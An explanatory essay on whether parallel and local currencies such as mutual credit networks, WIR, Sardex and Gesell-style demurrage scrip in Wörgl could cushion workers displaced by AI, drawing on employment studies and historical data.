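# Parallel and local currencies as a cushion for workers displaced by AI

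## What a parallel currency is, and what AI displacement would ask of it

A complementary currency, also called a parallel currency, is a means of payment that people use alongside the national money without replacing it. Some, called local currencies, are paper notes that only one town or region accepts. Others are entries in a ledger that a few thousand firms share. People have often started them when national money was scarce, in depressions and fiscal crises, so that those with goods to sell and spare time could keep trading. Some writers now propose them as a response to labour displacement, the loss of jobs or wages because machines do the work more cheaply. The question is whether a second currency could keep people trading if artificial intelligence takes their paid work, and whether it could also give them a share of the gains.

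Sharing the gains from AI is much harder than enabling trade. Trade needs only a means of payment that people will accept from one another. Sharing the gains requires moving purchasing power from those who profit from AI to those who lose wages because of it, and issuing a new currency does not do that by itself. Whether a scheme can do it depends on who issues the money, what backs it and whether holders can exchange it for national money.

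### Four designs

Gelleri, in *The Phenomenon of Complementary Currencies*, counts five types, including cryptocurrencies and special-purpose schemes such as credits for looking after the elderly. Gelleri founded the Chiemgauer, a regional currency in Bavaria, and writes as an advocate, but the sorting is useful whatever one thinks of the cause. Regrouped for the question of AI and wages, the designs that matter most are these:

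| Design | Who issues it | What backs it | Exchange into national money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual credit | Members, by overdrawing their accounts | The debtors' duty to sell to other members | Normally none |
| Convertible local notes | An association or a town | National money held in reserve | Usually for businesses only, often at a fee |
| Scrip accepted for taxes | A town, province or colony | The issuer's promise to take it as tax | Not necessary |
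| Time credits | Members, through a central ledger | Other members' willingness to work an hour | None |

In mutual credit, a buyer's overdraft creates the seller's balance. Say every account starts at zero and a printer buys 500 worth of carpentry. The printer's account falls to −500, the carpenter's rises to +500, and the total is still zero. The carpenter spends the 500 with an accountant, the accountant spends it with somebody else, and the printer's debt disappears when members buy 500 worth of printing. Nobody has to put in national money first, which is useful when banks are not lending. But the overdraft is still a loan, and Gelleri notes that overdraft limits mostly follow a member's capacity to supply the others, so a person whose skills have lost their market would get a small limit or none. The amount of trade also matters. By Gelleri's figures, Bartercard, a network in Australia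 and New Zealand, has about 6,000 businesses and a turnover of $150 million a year, or some $25,000 per business, which is a useful sideline for a small firm.

Residents buy convertible local notes, by contrast, with national money. A resident gives the issuer 100 euros, receives 100 in notes and spends them at a shop that has agreed to take them. The shop can spend the notes again or return them for euros, for a fee that Gelleri puts at between zero and ten per cent. Small issuers usually keep the whole reserve untouched, so selling the notes adds no purchasing power but directs money that residents already had towards local shops. Some issuers let cooperative or savings banks lend against the reserve, which adds credit. Most of these notes expire, and a few carry demurrage, a regular charge for holding money that is meant to make people spend it sooner.

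Scrip is paper that a town, firm or association issues as a substitute for national money. A town without cash can pay a road crew in scrip, and local shops will take it if they can use it to pay taxes they owe the town. The American colonies issued scrip from the end of the seventeenth century. According to Gelleri, they at first guaranteed redemption, then dropped the guarantees because the provinces seldom had the means to honour them and people had come to trust the notes as a way of paying tax. The issuer gains new purchasing power by creating money and spending it, which is called seigniorage. This makes tax-backed scrip the most interesting of the four designs for anyone who wants to hand out income. However, the town's tax revenue limits how much scrip people will want. A town that collects two million euros a year in taxes cannot expect its residents to want ten million euros' worth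 of its notes for long. The town also collects one euro less for every euro of tax paid in scrip.

In a time-credit scheme, a member who spends an hour driving a neighbour to hospital earns one credit and can spend it on an hour of anyone's gardening or tuition. Xu, Sellers and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Longevity*, point out that this goes beyond barter, since someone other than the neighbour can repay the help, and can do so later. Because every hour counts the same, the scheme favours members whose work earns little on the market, and presumably gives a plumber or a dentist less reason to join.

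### What makes a second money circulate, and what drains it

Velocity is the number of times a unit of money is spent in a given period. Economists relate it to trade through the equation of exchange:

MV = PT

In the equation MV = PT, M is the amount of money, V is its velocity, P is the average price of a transaction and T is the number of transactions. The equation is true by definition, because the total money spent equals the total value of the purchases.

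Suppose a town has 10,000 local notes worth one euro each, and each note changes hands 12 times a year. Residents then spend 120,000 euros' worth of notes a year, which covers 6,000 purchases at an average of 20 euros. If the notes change hands twice as often, spending doubles to 240,000 euros, but the equation doesn't determine whether people buy more or prices rise. The town may get 12,000 purchases at the old price if its bakers and workshops have spare capacity, or the same 6,000 purchases at 40 euros each if everyone is already busy. Total spending may not rise either, because residents may simply be using notes to buy bread they used to buy with euros, so turnover alone doesn't show how much a local currency benefits the town.

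Gelleri reports that regional currencies circulate faster than national ones, and there is little reason to doubt this, since nobody saves in them. But faster circulation does not make the stock of money any larger. To pay 100 people 1,000 euros a month, or 1.2 million a year, the same town would need at least 100,000 notes at the original velocity, ten times what it has. In practice it would need more, because the notes must also pass through the shops between paydays.

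Leakage is spending that leaves the area or the network because what people want is sold elsewhere. If residents respend 60 of every 100 euros they receive in local shops and businesses, an outside payment of 100 euros leads to 100 + 60 + 36 and so on, or 250 euros of local spending in total. If they respend only 20, the total is 125. A local currency is meant to raise the share respent locally because it can't be spent elsewhere. But it cannot make the town produce diesel or antibiotics, and a grocer who accepts it still has to pay a wholesaler in another region in euros. For most places, a subscription to an AI model is almost entirely leakage, because the company, its staff and its data centres are somewhere else.

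Convertibility, the right to exchange the currency for national money, solves the grocer's problem but reopens the leak. It also limits how far the notes can fall in value. If the issuer will always give a business 95 euros for 100 in notes, no business has a reason to sell them for much less. Without such a right, the notes trade at a discount that depends on how much of an ordinary budget they can cover. Suppose a household receives 1,000 in local notes and can spend 600 at face value. It needs euros for the rent, so it sells the other 400 at 20% off and gets 320. Its income is then really 920, and the household has lost 80. Manna, a cryptocurrency that pays a weekly basic income to everyone who registers, is an extreme case. When Gelleri wrote, more than 660 million Manna were in circulation and few businesses took them. Each was worth less than a thousandth of a dollar, so the whole issue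 was worth perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars.

A difference in value between two currencies also affects which one people spend. According to Gresham's law, when sellers must accept both at face value, people spend the currency they value less and keep the other. A customer who has both euros and a less valued local currency will spend the local currency first. If sellers can refuse the weaker currency or charge more in it, people may stop using it instead.

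Gresham's law keeps local notes moving, as their issuers want, but this means a high velocity can be a sign that people are trying to get rid of them. The notes then collect with whoever is least able to refuse them, such as a shop short of customers or a town employee on a fixed contract. Displaced workers who received an income in such notes would be in much the same position.

### AI and jobs in late 2026

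AI has not so far produced mass unemployment. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through the records of the payroll company ADP. The paper ranked occupations by exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

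Young workers are the exception. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The paper's headline figure is that exposed occupations employ 19% fewer young people than they would if their young workforce had grown as fast as the one in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people, with no matching rise in departures, and base pay has barely changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement workers.

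Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures only as a description of the gap, not as an estimate of how much of it AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is weaker in national surveys. When the first edition of the study came out in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported. That explanation looks less plausible now, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

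French data show a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. Yet contract terminations are falling too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. AI can replace workers, but it can also make them productive enough that firms want more of them. According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), research cannot yet determine the net effect because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

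Canadian studies differ on how much AI is affecting employment. Researchers at the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more difficulty finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while the rate at which workers lose or leave jobs is about the same at all levels of exposure. The Logic reports that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers widened from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 in 2025. Statistics Canada, the national statistics office, has found less sign of an AI effect. Its *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew up to December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure. A newer study by the agency reached the conclusion stated in the headline of MoneySense's article about it, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.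 The Bank's researchers don't say that AI alone explains their result either, so the disagreement is more about why hiring is weak than about whether it is.

If AI is behind these patterns, most of the people it has hurt so far never got the job. A credit network that sets overdraft limits by a firm's headcount or expected sales would therefore do little for a 23-year-old with no firm and no customers.

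### Two reasons for being out of work

A roofer may have no orders because the neighbours have lost income and are putting off repairs. They still need the work done and would still choose this roofer, but they don't have the money. Economists call this a lack of demand. In displacement, a worker such as a translator may have no orders because a client with plenty of money now uses a machine for a fraction of the old fee. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether customers with more money would hire the same person again at the old wage.

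Real cases often have mixed causes. CSLS's *The Weakest Link*, a 2026 report from a research centre on living standards, finds that the slowing economy is clearly part of the explanation for young Canadians, which leaves room for other causes.

Gelleri lists idle productive capacity and a shortage of purchasing power among the conditions under which complementary currencies may work. Both conditions hold in the roofer's town. The translator is also idle, but the client was never short of money, and it is an open question whether a remedy for slumps would help the translator.

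### Four tests

Any scheme that claims to cushion displaced workers should be judged by who gains from it. Turnover is a poor measure of this, as the equation of exchange shows. Better measures are trade that would not otherwise have happened, or income that reaches people who have lost it. A network can benefit shopkeepers without helping the unemployed.

Someone also has to cover the cost of a parallel currency. Shops may pay through exchange fees, holders of the notes through a discount or a holding charge, or the town by accepting its own notes in place of taxes. If the aim is to share the gains from AI, it matters whether any of the cost falls on the people and companies that receive those gains. None of the four designs ensures this automatically.

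A scheme's capacity also needs to be compared with the wages people have lost, because a large total of hours can represent few full-time jobs. Gelleri credits time banks in the United States with more than 2.5 million hours over fifteen years. That is about 167,000 hours a year, or roughly the work of 80 full-time workers. British time banks, with 4 million hours in ten years, match the work of fewer than 200.

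The final test is how long a scheme survives. Xu and colleagues interviewed the founders and coordinators of 23 American time banks. Of the seven that were no longer active, two had never got past planning and three had closed within a year of launching. Xu and colleagues argue that a short-lived time bank has not necessarily failed, since it can still meet its own goals or change how its members think about work and care. That seems right for a neighbourhood project, but a worker displaced by AI may need another income for decades, which a scheme that closes after a year cannot provide.

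## Business credit networks: the Swiss WIR and Sardex

The mutual credit networks WIR and Sardex have lasted far longer than most time banks. WIR, short for *Wirtschaftsring* ("economic circle"), has linked small Swiss businesses since 1934, and Sardex has done much the same in Sardinia since 2009. Both provide unusually good data on how firms use a second currency in a slump, because every payment passes through a central ledger.

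### How three firms trade without money

Stodder (2009), in *Complementary Credit Networks and Macro-Economic Stability*, explains mutual credit with three firms, each of which has what another wants. Suppose a carpenter needs a van repaired, a garage needs its accounts done and an accountant needs a bookcase. No two of them can barter, because in each pair only one wants what the other offers.

A shared ledger solves it. Say each job costs 100 credits and each firm may overdraw its account by 100:

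| | Carpenter | Garage | Accountant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carpenter pays garage for the repair | −100 | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Garage pays accountant for the accounts | −100 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Accountant pays carpenter for the bookcase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As in any mutual credit network, the balances always sum to zero. By the end, all three firms have what they wanted without spending any francs, and the credits have cancelled out.

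The garage could instead have let the carpenter pay later, as firms often do. But it would then have held a claim on the carpenter alone, which the accountant might well have refused. A WIR credit is final payment, and it has value because thousands of other members will accept it. Most deals mix WIR credits and francs. Under the rules Stodder describes, members had to settle at least 30% of a transaction in credits and could pay the rest in francs.

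### Why members cannot cash out

WIR sets each member's overdraft limit individually and charges no interest on short-term overdrafts. If a carpenter uses an overdraft to pay an accountant 100 credits and then goes out of business, the debt stays on the ledger, and the accountant can no longer spend the credits on the carpenter's work. Unless the network recovers the loss from collateral or covers it from fees, every holder will find credits a little harder to spend. WIR freezes the credit of persistent defaulters, which limits only later losses.

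WIR does not redeem credits for Swiss francs. The credits began as overdrafts, so no francs back them. Redemption would also stop credits from circulating among members. An accountant who could turn 100 credits into 100 francs might buy a cheaper bookcase from a furniture chain, and the carpenter would then have no way to earn the credits needed to repay the debt.

The drawback is that credits are worth less than francs, so sellers raise their prices to match. In February 2008 Stodder looked up 20 used cars on WIR's French-language website and compared their prices with those of cars of the same make, model and year on a British site. The WIR prices were 47% higher on average, with a standard deviation of 29%, and only two of the cars were cheaper in WIR.

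Stodder reports a significance level of 6.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold. That figure appears to come from dividing the average by the standard deviation, which measures the spread among individual cars. Dividing by the standard error of the average (29/√20, or about 6.5) would make the result highly significant. A bigger problem is that 20 British prices are a poor guide to what the same cars would have cost in Swiss francs.

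However, later evidence points the same way. A 2017 Swiss television report put the price of 100 WIR francs at 65 Swiss francs, according to the conference paper *New Evidence about the Swiss Wirtschaftsring* (Schroeder, 2022). At that rate, a seller who wants the equivalent of 100 Swiss francs has to charge about 154 WIR francs. The network's rules require members to charge the same price in both currencies, but Schroeder notes that members often ignore them.

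### Ninety years of WIR

WIR's founders admired Silvio Gesell, who wanted money to lose value over time, and the network at first issued scrip with a holding charge. But Schroeder traces its basic design to German clearing associations, which the founders came to know through a Danish imitation of them. WIR nearly failed within a few years. It had given small businesses very cheap loans without adequate security, and the Swiss banking commission ordered it to repair its finances and appoint a new managing director. In the restructuring of 1939, the 16 founders gave up 95% of their shares. WIR could not remedy Switzerland's shortage of goods during the Second World War.

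WIR had 814 participants in 1948, when it dropped the scrip and the holding charge, and more than 12,000 by 1960. In 1958 it excluded larger suppliers, along with private individuals who had no connection to a participating business. Werner Zimmermann, one of the founders, objected to excluding individuals, but the decision had a logic, since every buyer in a clearing system must eventually sell something to the other members and these people had nothing to offer.

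Another dispute concerned members who sold their credits for francs at a discount. By the early 1970s this trade was almost official. Its defenders said it helped members short of cash, while its critics said it had turned WIR into a market for cheap goods. WIR banned the trade in autumn 1973, though some of it continued secretly. Schroeder regards the ban as the basis for the healthy growth that followed.

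WIR's biggest boom came from mortgages. In the early 1990s a borrower paid about 8% a year for a second mortgage in Swiss francs, while WIR charged 1.75% for one in credits. Turnover rose from 1.07 billion francs in 1987 to 2.52 billion in 1993. Borrowers paid builders partly in WIR credits, and builders who wanted the work had to accept them and then find suppliers who would take them. When a Swiss institute surveyed 7,263 participants in 1994, 28% said WIR had met their expectations, 51% said it had partly met them, and 68% said they would join again.

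After that WIR shrank. Turnover fell to 1.65 billion francs in 2003. The number of participants hardly changed, so the average participant's trade fell from about 33,000 francs a year to 21,000. In 2015 turnover was 1.35 billion. Schroeder blames near-zero interest rates, which left WIR unable to undercut ordinary loans.

The cooperative, now called Bank WIR, has prospered by becoming an ordinary bank. In 2024 it had assets of more than 6.6 billion francs and a mortgage book of 4.9 billion. Bank WIR's *Starkes Zinsergebnis, starke VIAC-Ergebnisse* (2026) reported that it earned 17.7 million francs in 2025 and credited higher interest income and VIAC, its financial technology business. Profit for the first half of 2026 fell by about 14% to 11.5 million, according to finanzen.ch's *Bank WIR-Aktie* (2026). These figures do not measure how much members still trade in WIR francs. But the first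 2026 issue of WIRinfo, the members' magazine, covers a trade fair in Dietikon and introduces new participants, so the network is still running.

### Turnover when the economy shrinks

Stodder's explanation of why WIR should be counter-cyclical starts with a firm that needs a certain quantity of inputs. It buys what it can with francs and the rest with WIR:

WIR turnover = c × (K − F)

In this simplified version of the model, K is the quantity of inputs the firm needs, F is the quantity it can buy with francs, and c is the price of a unit in WIR. Suppose K is 100 and c is 1.2. If a credit squeeze cuts F from 95 to 90, the firm's spending in WIR doubles from 6 to 12.

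The argument depends on K staying the same. In Stodder's model, a slump is a shortage of francs, which a second currency can replace, and the firm still wants to produce as much as before. If customers cancel orders and the firm needs only 95 units, its WIR spending stays at 6, so the second currency does not by itself make up for the lost orders.

Stodder tested the prediction on annual figures from 1948 to 2003. WIR turnover and Swiss GDP both grew over those years, so a simple comparison would only show that they rose together. For the same reason, Stodder warns against reading a counter-cyclical effect into the close match between turnover and unemployment on a graph. An error-correction model separates the long run from the short run. It first estimates how much turnover normally goes with a given level of GDP. It then explains each year's change in turnover by how far turnover was from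 that normal level and by the recent changes in turnover and GDP. With Stodder's estimates for the whole period, it looks like this:

change in turnover = −0.045 × (last year's gap from the normal level) + 0.72 × (last year's change in turnover) − 0.75 × (last year's change in GDP) + 0.54 × (the previous year's change in GDP) + other terms

The changes are roughly percentages, so the −0.75 means that if GDP growth is one percentage point lower this year, growth in WIR turnover will be about 0.75 points higher next year than it would otherwise have been. The positive 0.54 suggests that part of this gain disappears a year later, though the evidence for this is weaker.

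The extra turnover comes mostly from members spending existing credits faster. In further regressions, Stodder found that the stock of credits tends to shrink a little in bad years, while velocity rises more than enough to offset this. Stodder and Lietaer (2016), in *The Macro-Stability of Swiss WIR-Bank Credits*, looked at the pattern by industry and found that in a recession larger firms hold bigger WIR balances, while smaller ones spend their credits more quickly. That fits Stodder's view of WIR as a lifeline for small firms, which banks are most likely to turn away when money is tight.

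The link between unemployment and WIR turnover weakened around 1973. Before then, a 10% rise in the number of unemployed people preceded a rise in turnover of about 0.8% to 1%, compared with 0.2% to 0.4% afterwards. The earlier estimate calls for some caution because Switzerland had so little registered unemployment in those years that a 10% change could mean a handful of people. Before 1973, slower growth in M2, a broad measure of the national money supply that includes most bank deposits, also preceded faster growth in WIR turnover, but this effect largely vanished afterwards.

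The results for GDP are less clear. The response after one year was about as strong in both periods, and Stodder found no significant difference between them. But after 1973 the response reversed in the second year, which it had not done in the earlier period.

Stodder's preferred explanation is the ban on selling credits for francs. A firm that can sell its credits for cash to cover wages or rent, even at a loss, will accept them more readily in bad times. This is plausible, but Stodder acknowledges that much else changed at about the same time, including the end of fixed exchange rates and the rise in inflation. If the explanation is right, the ban to which Schroeder attributes WIR's later growth also made WIR less useful in a recession.

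Stodder's regressions also omit interest rates, although cheap loans drove the boom of the early 1990s. Some of the apparent effect of recessions may instead come from expensive bank credit, which often comes just before recessions.

### Did WIR make recessions milder?

Firms may use WIR more in recessions without making those recessions milder. Stodder tested the direction of influence with Granger causality, a test of whether past values of one series help to predict another. Over the whole period, past GDP helped to predict WIR turnover, but past turnover did not help to predict GDP. When Stodder split the data at 1973, each usually helped to predict the other, which is hard to reconcile with the full-period result. Stodder comments that WIR is too small to be an important determinant of Swiss GDP.

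In 2003, WIR members held 784 million francs in credits, equal to 0.165% of M2. If Swiss GDP had fallen 1% short that year, the full-period estimate implies that WIR turnover would have risen by about 0.75%, or 12 million francs, the following year. Swiss GDP was over 400 billion francs, so the shortfall would have been more than 4 billion. WIR would have made up about 0.3% of it, even if none of the extra sales would have happened otherwise.

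Stodder and Lietaer argue that WIR has a greater impact on the Swiss economy than its turnover suggests, because spending in WIR leads to further spending. But even if each extra franc of WIR turnover led to ten francs of activity, 97% of the shortfall would remain. Stodder expects a larger network to work just as well. He may be right, but nobody has run one large enough to test this.

Stodder's regressions show how WIR responds to the economy, but they contain no estimate of how much worse Swiss recessions would have been without it. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009), a paper on the financial crisis, goes further than the evidence allows. It cites Stodder for the idea that WIR may contribute to Switzerland's "proverbial stability" and recommends a similar system elsewhere.

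Schroeder accepts that turnover rises in downturns but thinks Stodder is wrong to analyse WIR as a stock of money with a velocity, almost as if it had its own central bank. Schroeder sees WIR as a separate market whose members agree to buy from one another, with a ban on cashing out that keeps their trade within the network. A hotel with empty rooms in November can fill some of them with WIR members, who have fewer places to spend their credits and so may accept a higher price. This gives the hotel a reason to join in good years as well as bad ones.

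It also means that some of the gain comes from non-members. Schroeder quotes an earlier study of WIR which concluded that its members' turnover comes "at the expense of outsiders". One story in the paper shows that members understand this. A WIR press officer overheard a restaurant owner warning another not to join, because WIR was a nuisance and suppliers refused it. The officer later checked the account of the owner who gave the warning and found a six-figure yearly income in WIR, no trouble spending it and a WIR loan for the kitchen. If WIR diners would otherwise have eaten at the restaurant next door, the network has moved trade between businesses without adding to it. Stodder's data do not show how much of the turnover was taken from other businesses in this way.

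### Sardex

Sardex is much smaller than WIR, and one credit counts as one euro. Ancona, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation and Heterogeneity Shape the Resilience of Community Currency Networks*, analysed every payment in the network from January 2022 to December 2024:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 5,461 | 5,343 | 4,744 |
| Employees | 2,581 | 2,858 | 2,788 |
| Consumers | 6,604 | 14,452 | 6,170 |
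| All active accounts, including the operator's | 14,649 | 22,657 | 13,704 |
| Payments (million euros) | 60.2 | 61.7 | 55.7 |

Little of the jump in active accounts in 2023 was real growth. That year one of the operator's accounts paid an average of 8 euros to each of 9,922 consumers, which looks like a promotion. Nearly 11,000 of the accounts that were active in 2023 and gone by 2024 had received credits without ever spending any. The number of businesses is a better guide, and it fell by 13% in two years. The value of payments fell by about 10% in 2024 alone.

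Most of the departing accounts had contributed little to trade. A third of the accounts active in 2022 were gone a year later, as were 60% of those active in 2023. Each departing group had handled less than 6% of payments by value in its last active year. The 7,381 accounts active in all three years handled more than 80%.

Trade among the active members is strongly circular. In 2024, just over half of the accounts belonged to a core in which a chain of payments connected every member to every other, and about 97% of the money moved within it. The network contained 14,357 rings of three members, like the carpenter, the garage and the accountant, down from 16,623 in 2022. In each ring, every member paid the next at some point during the year, though not necessarily with the same credit.

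To learn what holds the network together, Ancona and colleagues compared it with random versions in which each account kept the same number of trading partners but the partners themselves were shuffled. The real network's core held 52.5% of accounts in 2024, slightly more than the 49.1% in the random versions. They suggest that less active members imitate busier ones by choosing to trade with them. A simpler explanation is that popular shops have many customers. Ancona and colleagues also found that payments between businesses and individuals greatly enlarge the core, and they conclude that a mixed membership makes the network more resilient.

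This is weaker evidence of resilience than it sounds, because the study did not simulate ordinary members leaving. When it removed the operator's accounts, about 65% of the remaining accounts still formed a core, which suggests that the network does not depend heavily on the operator. But accounts with more than 40 incoming payments a year receive nearly two-thirds of the money, and the effect of losing a few dozen of the largest is untested.

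Sardex lets employers pay part of a salary in credits, which is its most interesting feature for workers. In 2024 businesses paid 6.3 million euros' worth of credits to 2,609 employees, or about 2,400 euros each over the year. Wages were probably only part of this, since the average employee received 38 payments of about 63 euros, too many for monthly pay alone. Employees spent about as much as they received, at 849 businesses. Even if all of it had been wages, the total would equal only about 260 salaries of 24,000 euros a year, and it goes to people who already have a job with a member business.

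## Demurrage: money designed to lose value

WIR kept growing for decades after it dropped its holding charge, so a second currency can work without one. But Silvio Gesell (1862–1930), the German businessman whose ideas inspired WIR's founders, considered the charge essential. September's *A sustainable miracle?* (2026) recounts that Gesell moved to Argentina at 24 and took up economics after a severe depression there in the 1890s. He came to believe that money causes slumps because it holds its value too well.

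### Why money should rot

Gesell's argument has four steps:

1. Most things people sell lose value while they wait for a buyer. Bread goes stale, machines rust, and a carpenter who finds no work today cannot sell today's hours tomorrow. Money keeps.
2. The owner of money can therefore wait, and the seller of goods cannot. Gesell thought this was why lenders could charge interest.
3. When prices are falling or the future looks bad, owners of money do wait. Goods pile up, firms lay people off and prices fall further, which makes waiting pay even better.
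4. A charge for holding money removes the advantage. The owner now loses by waiting, as the baker does, and so spends the money or lends it cheaply.

Gesell wrote that good money "rots like potatoes, rusts like iron". He proposed charging holders a thousandth of a note's face value each week, or 5.2% a year. They would pay by buying stamps and sticking them on the note, hence the name stamp scrip. If prices fall by 5% a year, 100 marks kept in a drawer will buy about 5% more after a year, and the charge takes back roughly that gain. If prices fall by 10%, holders still gain by waiting, so the charge is too low to discourage them from keeping the money.

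Gesell wanted this money to replace the national currency, as part of a socialist programme to abolish interest and land rent. *Silvio Gesell's Theory and Accelerated Money Experiments* (Blanc, 1998) points out that the experiments were always local. This difference matters because step 4 works only if people have no better way to store their wealth, and users of a local currency can still save in the national one.

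In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes called Gesell a "strange, unduly neglected prophet" whose work contained "flashes of deep insight". He thought the idea of stamped money was sound, but considered a charge of 5.2% too high for the time and expected that the right rate could only be found by trial and error. He also saw a gap in Gesell's argument. People like to hold money because they can exchange it for anything else at once, and many other assets offer some of the same convenience. If banknotes lost value, people who wanted safety could move into bank deposits, loans repayable on demand, foreign money, jewellery or gold. The charge would then reduce their holdings of banknotes without increasing their spending on goods.

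*From Keynes' Liquidity Preference to Gesell's Basic Interest*, an Edinburgh discussion paper, disputes this. It argues that Keynes was mistaken about the defects and that, in theory, only Gesell's reform solves the problem both men had identified. Whether or not the paper is right about national currencies, the objection is harder to answer for a local one, because the obvious substitute is the national money, which every shop in town also takes.

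The American economist Irving Fisher had much more modest aims for this kind of money. In *Stamp Scrip*, Fisher (1933) described the scrip as a temporary substitute for currency that had disappeared in the Depression. He rejected Gesell's theory of interest and expected the scrip to be withdrawn once it had finished "priming the pump".

The American version retired notes automatically. Ottacher (2007), in *Der Welt ein Zeichen geben*, a history of the Wörgl experiment, describes a bill that would have put a billion dollars of such scrip into circulation. Whoever held a one-dollar note would have had to add a two-cent stamp every week. After 52 weeks the stamps would have brought in $1.04, enough to redeem the note with four cents left over. Congress did not pass the bill, but many American towns issued scrip with a 2% weekly stamp, twenty times Gesell's rate. Gesell's charge is meant to encourage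 spending permanently, while Fisher's repays a one-year loan by taxing whoever holds the note on stamp day. A Swiss follower of Gesell complained that the Americans hadn't understood the idea.

### Wörgl's labour certificates

The best-known trial of Gesell's idea took place in Wörgl, an Austrian railway town of about 4,300 people, in 1932 and 1933. Its mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, was a railwayman and trade unionist who had read Gesell and followed an earlier experiment in Bavaria. The owner of a closed coal mine there had borrowed 40,000 Reichsmarks, reopened the mine and paid the miners in *Wära*, a private scrip with a 1% monthly stamp. Shops took it because the miners had nothing else to spend, and manufacturers could exchange it for coal. After two years without work, the miners used their first wages to pay debts and buy necessities. They would surely have done the same with ordinary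 marks, so there is reason to doubt the journalist Hans Cohrssen, whom Fisher quotes as sure that the same loan paid out in marks would have been hoarded.

Wörgl had about 350 unemployed residents, or 1,500 unemployed people counting the neighbouring parishes. The town owed 1.3 million schillings to a savings bank in Innsbruck, and its residents were far behind with their taxes. In July 1932 the town's welfare committee and then its council unanimously approved the mayor's plan. They had 2,000 notes each of 1, 5 and 10 schillings printed, worth 32,000 schillings in all, and called them labour certificates.

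Trustees, including the parish priest, held the certificates and sold them to the town at par for schillings, which went into a reserve at the local Raiffeisen bank. The town paid its regular staff half, and later three-quarters, of their wages in certificates, and paid relief workers entirely in certificates. At the start of each month the holder had to add a stamp costing 1% of the face value. Anyone could change certificates into schillings at the town hall or the bank for a 2% fee. Residents could use them to pay local taxes, rent and water charges. The town's shops took them at face value, but the post office and the railway refused them.

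The town had to put a schilling in reserve for every schilling of certificates. Unterguggenberger wrote in October 1932 that the scheme had not added to the means of payment, because the schillings were lying in the reserve. Ottacher corrects him, noting that the bank lent the reserve to wholesalers at 6%, so both the schillings and the certificates were in use.

The addition was tiny, though. According to most accounts, no more than about 8,000 schillings' worth of certificates circulated at any one time. Ottacher gives a peak of 12,600 and an average of 5,490. That average is about 1.30 schillings per resident, compared with 159 schillings of national money per Austrian.

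### Roads, a ski jump and fewer unemployed

The town asphalted streets, extended the sewers, installed street lighting, and built a concrete bridge and a ski jump. The 1932 works cost more than 100,000 schillings. The accounts for 1933 are lost, but Ottacher estimates that year's works cost roughly another 80,000. Prices did not noticeably rise. A Swiss politician who went from shop to shop asking for complaints heard only one, that the stamps should stick better.

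Unemployment fell by less in Wörgl than the 25% usually cited, and rose by less in Austria as a whole than the usual 19%. The 25% leaves out people who lost their jobs in Wörgl during 1933. Ottacher reports a fall of between 11% and 16% with them included. Kuhn (2007), in *Das Wörgler Freigeldexperiment 1932/33*, gives a fall of about 20% and a national rise of over 10%. Based on the national totals in Ottacher's book, 557,000 unemployed in 1932 and 598,000 in 1933, the rise was only about 7%.

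The direction still seems right, and the public works programme accounts for the jobs. The relief works employed 20 men at the start, 45 after six weeks and 60 after twelve, and another 30 to 40 people found work with suppliers. That is a real difference in a town with 350 unemployed, but any town that hired 60 men would have seen something similar. That leaves the question of how a town with no money could pay them.

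### Who paid for the works

Mayor Unterguggenberger's *The End Results of the Wörgl Experiment* lists three sources of money for the works of 1932: the town's increased revenue, a subsidy of 3.50 schillings per worker per day from an unemployment fund, and a provincial grant of 12,000 schillings for materials. He gives no total for the subsidy, but if the numbers of men are right, they worked six days a week and the fund paid for all of them, it would have come to about 19,500 schillings by the end of the year.

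| Source of money | Schillings |
|---|---|
| Tax arrears collected in 1932 | 77,327 |
| Unemployment fund subsidy (estimate) | about 19,500 |
| Provincial grant | 12,000 |
| Stamps, exchange fees and notes sold to collectors, 1932–33 | 2,005 |

Back taxes and outside help add up to about 109,000 schillings, enough to cover the works. The town's earnings from the certificates themselves over the whole experiment would have covered about 2% of the cost of the works.

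Ernst Bundsmann, a professor at Innsbruck, called the Wörgl experiment "all bluff" because the town's total revenue had fallen slightly, from 319,731 schillings in 1931 to 315,356 in 1932. Unterguggenberger replied that the 1931 figure included a one-off payment of 76,425 schillings, and that the federal and provincial portions had since shrunk by about 29,000. Without that payment and those portions, revenue did rise, from about 151,000 schillings to 252,000. But if these totals include overdue taxes from earlier years, as they seem to, collecting those taxes accounts for about three-quarters of the rise.

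It is also unclear whether the certificates brought in all of those debts. The 77,327 schillings cover the whole of 1932, but the first certificates went out on 31 July. Fisher reports that the town collected 4,542 schillings of arrears in the first month of the scheme, a pace that would have brought in about 23,000 by the end of the year. Collections may well have sped up, but the mayor's figure does not show that they did. The size of the original debt is uncertain too, because the mayor puts the arrears at the end of 1931 at 83,000 schillings here but at 118,000 in his report to the provincial government.

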